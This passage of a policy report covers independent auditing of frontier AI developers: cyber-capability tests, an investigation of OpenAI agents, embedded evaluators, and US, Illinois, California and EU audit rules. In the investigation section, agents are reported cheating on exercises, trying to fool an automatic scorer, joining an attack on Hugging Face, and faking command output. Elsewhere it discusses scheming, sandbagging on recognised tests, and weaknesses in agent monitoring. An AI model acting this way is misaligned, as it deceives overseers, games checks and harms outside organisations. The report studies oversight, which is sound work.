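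AISI said it could not tell from these results whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation, because the test network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems it had to get through to reach the equipment, so the failure is weak evidence that it couldn't attack a power station.

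A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. The April report was therefore out of date by May as a guide to the danger to industrial systems, although the model still had the same name.

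AISI tested only the model. Its results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, but they can't show whether Anthropic chose the right partners or kept the model's files secure.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a report on how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the report's opening, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

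*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the Redwood investigator Ryan Greenblatt (2026), describes how agents behaved when OpenAI gave them hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately shared a message board and found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then mistakenly inferred that an automatic scorer might fail them for cheating, and spent days trying to fool it. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which around 700 agents joined, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

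The investigators learned why the agents acted as they did by reading about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. No test of the finished model would have revealed those reasons, which is a good argument for letting auditors see internal records.

But auditors need to check the records too. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents deliberately faked the output of a command. These fakes were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no sign that agents had altered the underlying records for that week. An auditor who relies on a model's logs should still make sure the model can't write to them.

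OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. The investigators covered 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of its response. They also could not run the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from its own researchers as well. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, to get through the material in time.

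Within those limits, the report convincingly explains how the agents behaved in one week. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back twice when the first data proved inadequate. But most of California's case against OpenAI concerns what the company knew and did, which the investigators had no permission to examine.

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities in the internal system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI later told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in late October, about seven weeks after the Astra rollout began. OpenAI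 could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have often worked on a model shortly before its launch. Some evaluators object that testing at that point misses behaviour that appears during training or the company's internal use of the model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Evaluators embedded in the company would be present during both.

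In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission that although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

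Anthropic committed to the idea at once, without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would adopt it too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and thezvi quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
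| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward | METR chooses what to investigate within that run |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
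| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for misaligned behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because supplying it isn't technically feasible, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can't publish what those employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, or removes evidence from a report, Apollo may tell readers how that weakens its conclusions, a right the evaluators in the summer pilot did not have.

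This is deep access by the standards of the field, but less than an employee has. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and they will stay for weeks or months. Thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the first task on Amodei's list. He quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers who had recently lost their jobs at OpenAI. Balesni wrote that none of his colleagues had a good answer when he asked why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them the access of an employee.

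The agreements concern whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, and have little to do with who should get a cyber-capable model. They therefore address the causes of the Hugging Face attack much more than the decision to release Astra. Transluce may come closer to examining release decisions in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to spend about eight weeks on a second assessment that includes how test results inform them. An assessor who found something alarming would still have to persuade OpenAI to act on it. In June, Amodei called for a stronger remedy, a government agency with the power to block a dangerous model, according to The Decoder.

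Anthropic's own arrangements go beyond a promise but are harder to assess. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could already request an outside review of a Risk Report. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. A fair test of the September commitment is whether the evaluators can do things OpenAI's assessors cannot, such as read staff messages, approach any employee and stay after delivering bad news.

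### The auditor and its client

An assessor that relies on a developer to invite it back has a reason to be lenient. Refusing payment only partly solves this. METR and Redwood took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but they still needed OpenAI to grant them access. According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI has in other cases paid assessors or subsidised their computing power, on terms that did not depend on the result.

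Goodfire's position is more awkward. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI, its client, considered buying it for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Declining to sell to a client shows some independence, but OpenAI might make a better offer.

Financial auditors have had a similar conflict of interest for much longer, since a listed company pays the firm that examines its accounts. Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and approved accounts that hid much of its debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline audit firms, though companies still pay their auditors.

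A financial auditor checks accounts against published accounting standards, while an AI auditor has no agreed standard for how often a safeguard may fail. A financial auditor can also refuse to approve the accounts if the company withholds records, and a listed company can't easily do without that approval. But an AI developer that disliked METR's questions could choose another auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose to copy much of this system. Standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for the most lenient auditor, and an oversight body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst and say so, as financial auditors do. At level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. These remedies are sensible, but Enron's auditor also worked under professional rules,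 so strict enforcement will matter more than the wording of the new rules.

Independent auditing may have too few people. METR took part in the Hugging Face investigation, the summer pilot and the November agreements, and Amodei names it as an example of the evaluators he has in mind. If one small organisation examines most of the leading developers, its blind spots affect its audits of all of them. It also sees the secrets of competing companies, and CNA reports that developers worry about evaluators taking such secrets to rivals. In the summer pilot, OpenAI dealt with this by accompanying the evaluators and having them use devices that never left the building.

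A lead auditor can hire specialists for parts of the work, which is faster than training more people. This would also help with Lie and Schneier's worry about unfamiliar software, because the auditor could bring in an engineer who knows turbine controllers.

### Limits of the tests

Tests of cyber skills quickly become too easy. By May, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's standard set every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, so AISI could no longer measure how much further the model's abilities went. AISI planned harder networks with active defences, but by December the Astra models could beat its better-protected network as well. A test that every new model passes still shows that the models are dangerous, but not which is more dangerous or whether a company was right to treat one as Critical and another as only High.

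A model may also behave better because it has recognised a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained a model called o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information relevant to its task, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that the model's growing awareness of being tested may have distorted the results. A cyber-capable model that recognised an evaluation could similarly hold back and appear weaker than it is.

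Because models may recognise tests, the best check is to look at what they do when nobody is testing them. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine their developers during internal use, and METR will sample records from training. Goodfire's study of models' internal workings might reveal that a model has recognised a test, though that science is still new. An auditor who can only send the model questions can't do any of this.

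A clean result is also less reassuring when it rests on only a few attempts. Suppose an auditor asks a model to carry out an attack ten times and it fails every time. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of four on average would still fail all ten in about one audit in 18. A criminal who made ten attempts with that model would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Auditors should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the result.

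Readers will often shorten "we found no evidence in three weeks" to "the model is safe". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the level of assurance behind each conclusion and the conditions under which it holds. They also want conclusions to expire automatically when the developer changes something important. Under that rule, AISI's April finding on Cooling Tower would have expired when Anthropic produced the stronger version, before anyone had retested the model.

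Some dangers will get past any audit. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to systematically log their agents' misbehaviour, and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst cases or at least review the company's own investigation. The investigators would need to look at how a model's training led to the behaviour, which the team at OpenAI in August was not allowed to do.

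## Which laws and agreements require outside audit

METR and Redwood could examine only what OpenAI let them see, because no law gave them a right to more. President Trump thinks the companies can manage without such laws. He told reporters in September that they understood they "have to self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. In the same article, Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, says that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm to Americans.

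People who want compulsory audits disagree about what should happen when an audit finds problems. In Illinois, the company will have to publish the findings. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

Letting the auditor stop a release would be risky, because a private firm with that power wouldn't answer to voters, and developers would have a strong reason to win it over. It would be safer for the auditor to report a serious finding immediately to an official who could order a delay and would have to justify it. Of the measures below, only the EU's AI Act gives officials this kind of power. The California row describes drafts from early 2025, which legislators could still amend.

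| Measure | Who is covered | Who audits | What is published | Power to stop a release | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | Six companies that signed | An outside auditor or evaluator working with the company | Nothing required | None | None | Signed September 2026, auditors due by 31 December |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor hired by the company | A summary and a redacted report | None based on an audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Audits from January 2028 |
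| **California SB 813 and AB 1405 (drafts)** | Developers that volunteer (SB 813), and auditors (AB 1405) | Private bodies approved by the state (SB 813) | Details of enrolled auditors (AB 1405) | None | No legal defence without a certificate (SB 813) | 2027 for enrolment (AB 1405) |
| **EU AI Act** | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The EU's AI Office, or experts it appoints | No duty to publish an evaluation | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

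### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the term he now wants federal agencies to use for AI. The text fits on one page and asks each company for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

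1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

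Banks and listed companies already use similar arrangements. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* supports the principle that managers should not be the only people judging whether their controls work. But it points out that the Accord names no auditors, sets no standard for what they must test, and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord specifies no single testing method. Two companies could both keep the promise even if one invited an auditor for a year and the other for two weeks.

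The Accord also leaves the release decision with the company. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which may delay a launch or do nothing, and the public need not be told in either case. None of the four layers addresses who should receive a cyber-capable model first.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to do three things by 31 December: form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would put the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, but they only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies settle the standards the auditors are supposed to check. They could use that month to learn how each company works, but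 they should not help write the standards, because they would later be auditing their own work.

OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo, METR and others satisfy the third layer only on a generous reading, though OpenAI might argue that they qualify because the Accord accepts an evaluator as well as an auditor. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for assessments of whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, came closer to such an assessment than most of the work agreed in November.

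Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models did not sign either, so the Accord does not make them more careful.

AP notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The Accord mainly adds a public commitment with dates, which journalists and legislators can check. The Accord itself carries no penalty, and Trump calls it only "morally binding". But a company that falsely claimed to have followed it might face a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI. The signatories also conceded that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

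### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois had already done part of this in July, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, where one speaker mentioned Mythos.

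Illinois SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual audits of frontier developers. WTTW News reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds no audit requirement in New York's amended RAISE Act or California's SB 53.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a company that trains a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a safety framework from January 2028. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The framework must cover the thresholds for catastrophic risk, the protections the company will apply and the risks from its internal use of its models.

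Every year the company hires an auditor with proven competence in frontier model safety. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor receives the necessary materials under the company's confidentiality rules and checks whether the company followed its framework and how well its internal controls work. The lead auditor signs a report that lists serious departures from the rules, the methods used and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the full version while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

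Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial auditing.

The bigger limitation is that the audits test companies against their own standards, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out. A company could write weak safeguards into its framework, follow them exactly and receive a good report. The law makes this a little harder by specifying which subjects the framework must cover and requiring the company to publicly justify any material change.

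An annual audit also differs from a decision before release because it can come months after the model is out. If an auditor finishes in January 2028 and the company releases a cyber-capable model in February, the next auditor might not examine that release until January 2029. By then, if open-weight models still trail by the recent four to seven months, anyone could have downloaded one with similar abilities. The auditor might find that the company had skipped a required test, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, but neither would undo an attack that had already happened. Cooley describes a stricter rule in Vietnam, where AI systems classed as high-risk need independent testing before deployment and again after any significant change.

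One advantage of Illinois's approach is that defenders can use a model without waiting for an audit report. Expecting an audit every year also gives companies a reason to keep good records, including records of requests for delay that managers overruled.

The law's one outright ban takes effect in January 2027, when a large developer may no longer develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and operating without one can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day. An auditor's finding that a model is dangerous does not allow Illinois to forbid its release.

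Illinois requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but this duty is also narrow. Most categories of reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack on Hugging Face is not publicly known to have caused any of these. OpenAI would have had to report a similar attack only if its agents had deceived the company to get round its controls, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Whether an attack met that test could be disputed at length.

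### California's offer to developers

California's SB 813 was designed to reward developers who had their models certified, whereas Illinois threatens developers with penalties. In the bill's early drafts, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could choose whether to apply. A developer with a certified model would gain a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

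This offer might influence developers more than a $1 million penalty, because a lawsuit over a serious attack could cost far more. It would also ease the worry about sole liability that Anthropic raised in 2023.

If a certifier mistakenly approved a model and criminals used it to shut down a hospital, the hospital would find it harder to recover its losses from the developer. Certifiers would also compete for customers, and the easiest way to attract them is to be lenient. A sensible version of the scheme would end the legal protection as soon as the developer made an important change to the model, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit conclusions generally.

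The companion bill, AB 1405, covers the auditors. The California Legislature's April 2025 draft would require them to enrol with the state, name the kinds of AI systems they are qualified to examine, and list any certificates they hold. They would also have to describe their services in no more than 200 words and submit a standard procedure detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether it meets generally accepted industry best practices.

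A public register would help a developer's customers and insurers tell a serious auditor from a careless one. But the bill would work better once the profession or a public body had written the standards that frontier AI auditing still lacks. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has told officials to study whether a system of independent verification organisations is feasible, which is a slower but reasonable way to begin.

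### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act lets public officials examine a model and act on what they find. It applies to general-purpose models offered in the EU, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

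The European Commission can begin a case by requesting documents from the developer. If the answers do not show whether the company complied, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through the API that customers use or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw or recall it.

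A developer that refuses access or ignores an order can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the largest penalty Illinois can seek for a single violation. The voluntary code of practice also expects developers to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

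This comes closer than any US measure to having experts assess a model and accountable officials decide. But the Commission doesn't approve models before launch. Once a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, or clearly will, its developer has two weeks to tell the Commission. The developer can then release the model without waiting for an evaluation. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to use them.

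The powers also cover only models on the European market. A developer that disliked an order could stop selling there, and European hospitals would lose a tool that attackers elsewhere might still have. A recall would achieve little once people had downloaded an open-weight model. The Commission can restrict a model, but the Act gives it no power to make Anthropic supply one to a Polish water company. Lack of access was Europe's problem in the summer, when the US government blocked allies from using the strongest models.

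### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 29 September, the day of the Accord, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have required government review of models. The Senate can pass a bill quickly only if no member objects, so the objection doesn't show how a majority would vote.

Members of both parties have proposed other ways to involve outsiders. According to DLA Piper, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations, and large developers would hire one to audit them. This would be stricter than Illinois's law because an overly lenient auditor could presumably lose its licence, though the developer would still be its customer.

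Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, who wants accredited evaluators to work inside AI companies, is rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only weaker state laws, so Illinois could keep any stricter rules. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

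Other bipartisan proposals include evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The midterm elections on 3 November improved the prospects for some of these bills. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, and will take control in January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That is a sign of public interest, but voters who object to a nearby data centre may have no opinion about audits.

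The new Democratic majority will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support an audit bill. Trump, who prefers self-policing, could also veto it. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than the Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have.

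Democrats may also lose time arguing among themselves. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions but has no power to order an audit. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, especially the six where Democrats have just taken full control.

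### One country's audit in another

Lie and Schneier wanted countries to coordinate, but so far this has mostly meant cooperation between testers. The UK's AISI has tested leading American models and worked with CAISI, its US counterpart, on Kimi K3. But AISI gets access by agreement with developers and can't stop a release.

Even that access may get worse, since the US government reportedly wants to review new models before British testers see them. If AISI had to wait for the 30-day US preview to end, the public could lose some of its best independent evidence when it is most useful.

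Separate reviews would also use up time gained by restricting a model's release. If the United States, the UK and the EU each took 30 days, one after another, their reviews would take about three months, or between two-fifths and three-quarters of a four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight models. The three could review the model at the same time, but only if the developer and all three governments agreed.

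Accepting another country's audit would avoid much of this duplication, but the audits measure different things. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, EU officials investigate systemic risk, and the NSA compares a model with a secret threshold. A good result in one doesn't guarantee a good result in the others. The company may also sell versions with different filters in each place.

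Secrecy is harder to overcome, because a British regulator can't sensibly rely on an NSA decision if it can't read the standard behind it. Auditors with foreign staff would also have trouble if Washington repeated its June restrictions on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under those restrictions, a London firm could not have examined either model on the usual terms, however expert its staff.

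A government can more easily accept compliance with another government's standards in place of its own when both sets of standards are public. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime if the state judges that regime at least as strict as its own rules and the regime includes independent audits. A separate bill published by the Illinois General Assembly would go further, treating a developer's safety plan as sufficient if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice.

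Governments could start by agreeing on a few tests, such as an attack on the same simulated network with the same number of attempts, and sharing the results in confidence. This would be a more modest step than accepting each other's verdicts, because each government would still decide for itself how much risk to accept. Countries without a testing institute would gain the most, because they could set limits using measurements they couldn't make themselves.

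## Access for academic and civil-society researchers

Even if governments shared all their test results, they could still leave out most of the people who know how an infusion pump works, some of whom work in universities and small nonprofits. Lie and Schneier want these researchers to have funded access to cyber-capable models, because a developer's own staff will miss things that specialists would notice. The main reason for caution appears in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which argues that the greatest risk comes from users who deal with a model directly, since a malicious user can steer it towards an attack. Each research account adds a person who might do that, or whose login a criminal might steal.

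The disagreement is therefore about whether giving more researchers access would lead to more flaws being found than leaked. There is little direct evidence because few independent researchers have had access.

### What a medical-device laboratory could add

A university laboratory could buy second-hand infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, and look for security flaws in them. Its staff could copy the software off a pump and measure how much fluid the pump delivers. If a model reported a flaw in the code that controls the rate, they could check whether an attacker could use it to change the dose. A Glasswing partner has little reason to do this unless it makes pumps, and an auditor hired to examine OpenAI's monitoring probably doesn't have a pump to test.

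The laboratory could also test a developer's claims. *Mythos Grading Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that Anthropic's May update separates the model's own estimates from the findings that people had checked. The model had reported 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 28% of the high or critical findings, and about 9% of those they checked were false alarms. Someone without the model can't learn much more than that. The figures cover open-source projects, so they don't show how well the model works on pump software. The laboratory could find out by running it on pumps with known flaws and on the repaired versions, and could publish the results.

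Some useful research needs no access to a model, and civil-society groups will often need dates and totals more than they need access. For example, a patients' group could ask rural hospitals when they received a patch for their pumps, how long they took to install it and whether anyone had warned them. If Anthropic supplied the date it found each flaw, the group could work out how long people outside the partner list had been exposed.

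Researchers without a client can also publish dull or unwelcome results, such as a model finding nothing of value in ten pumps. Regulators use such independent work. By one count, it led directly to a quarter to a third of the US Federal Trade Commission's actions on software security and privacy over several years.

### Five ways to grant access

| Method | Cost | What the laboratory could do | Main risk |
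|---|---|---|---|
| **Usage credits** | Tens of thousands of dollars per project | Search pump software with a closed model | The developer favours friendly researchers |
| **Supervised secure facility** | A building, guards and expert staff | Use a model with its safeguards off | Supervisors block findings that should come out |
| **Publicly funded computing** | Heavy public spending on machines | Run open-weight models that no developer can withdraw | Nobody notices misuse |
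| **Vetted accounts with logging** | Identity checks and monitoring | Work at its own bench | A thief takes over an account, or the developer reads unpublished research |
| **Legal protection for good-faith testing** | Little money, but a new law or policy | Test pumps and models without fear of a lawsuit | Criminals claim to be researchers |

Anthropic has also tried giving people a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't ask the model for an exploit. This is much safer than an open account. However, the service is for code that the customer owns, and the laboratory doesn't own the code in its pump.

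Funding and an account with a model provider are of limited use to researchers if the manufacturer of the device they are testing, such as a pump, can sue them. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. A US copyright exemption, which officials reconsider every three years, also lets researchers get past software locks on devices they have lawfully acquired. Neither the policy nor the exemption prevents a manufacturer from suing for breach of contract.

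Researchers who test the AI model by trying to defeat its safeguards face a separate problem, because they may break the developer's terms and lose their accounts. A good law would protect both kinds of testing. It could limit protection to people who avoid harming others and warn the maker before publishing, so that criminals could not qualify simply by claiming to do research.

### The European rule for platform data

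The EU already requires some companies to share internal data with outside researchers. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets researchers studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

A national regulator decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also publish their results free of charge. The company has 15 days to object that it lacks the data, or that sharing it would expose trade secrets or weaken security. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

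A similar rule for cyber-capable models would take the choice of researchers away from the developer and guarantee publication. It would need stricter security, though, because someone who stole a researcher's account could keep producing new attacks until it was closed, whereas the harm from stolen platform data is to the people it describes. The regulator would have to let the developer suspend an account at once and justify the suspension afterwards. Article 40 provides no money, so the pump laboratory would still need a grant.

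### What researchers can get now

Anthropic has directed most of its support to people who build and maintain software. It chose the organisations that shared up to $100 million in Glasswing credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on open-source security, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation.

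In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund of usage credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The credits are for patching flaws, automating scans and patches, and trying new ways to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. The fund began with a few large pilot grants. The pump laboratory might get credits if it worked on open-source software that pumps use, but the fund is not intended for checking Anthropic's claims.

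Researchers have had a clearer route to an account since October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, and offers verified users three tiers with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

- **Defense Access** covers analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Individuals must show photo identification.
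- **Red Team Access** adds writing exploits and carrying out authorised attacks. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing critical systems such as power grids. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applications with the US government.

All three tiers allow independent research that ends in coordinated disclosure, so the laboratory could publish a pump flaw after warning the manufacturer. The rules give no such assurance for a paper about the model's own mistakes. Applicants also need a paid account.

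The laboratory would have the most trouble with the middle tier. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from in-house attack teams, testing firms and government teams, but has no category for a university laboratory. Help Net Security reports that users in this tier may test only systems they are authorised to assess, and a manufacturer might refuse permission. Filters still block actions that could cause physical harm. A filter may be unable to tell whether a pump is attached to a patient, so it could block a harmless test that changes the dose.

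OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted experts, researchers and organisations defending critical systems. The model can analyse software without its source code, the version that programmers write and read. This would suit the laboratory, because pump makers rarely publish their source code. According to Axios, OpenAI selects the users, as Anthropic does for its lower tiers.

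Public programmes offer researchers less help with closed models. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which gives computing time to researchers who apply. Canada is investing $2 billion over five years in its own AI computing, according to a March essay listed in Schneier's *Essays* (2026). Researchers can run open-weight models on public computers, but access to those computers doesn't give them a right to use Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

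Executive Order 14409 is intended to help public bodies and infrastructure operators with defensive tools, but National Law Review's *New AI Executive Order Signals Major Opportunities for Government Contractors* (2026) predicts that it will also lead to new contracts for security firms. A university might win one of these contracts, but it would then be working for a client rather than independently.

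### What a $100,000 grant would buy

The search that found the OpenBSD flaw cost just under $20,000. At that price, a grant of $100,000 would pay for five searches:

$100,000 ÷ $20,000 = 5

The laboratory also has to check the model's findings. Suppose each search produces 40 findings, and each takes four hours to check at $75 an hour. Checking would then cost $12,000 per search.

40 × 4 × $75 = $12,000

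A search would then cost $32,000, so the grant would cover three, with $4,000 left for pumps and other equipment. If the laboratory received the $100,000 as usage credits, it could run all five searches but would need another $60,000 in cash to check the results. A credits-only grant therefore helps established laboratories, which already have staff to check results, more than new ones.

Searching pump software could well cost more than searching OpenBSD. The thousand OpenBSD runs cost at most $20 each on average. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview after the free credits at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so reading a million tokens of pump software once would cost more than an average OpenBSD run. The laboratory could save money by using its knowledge of pumps to pick out the parts of the software that control the dose.

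Even so, the sums are small. Twenty such grants would cost $2 million, equal to 2% of the credits promised for Glasswing.

### Public criteria for trusted partners

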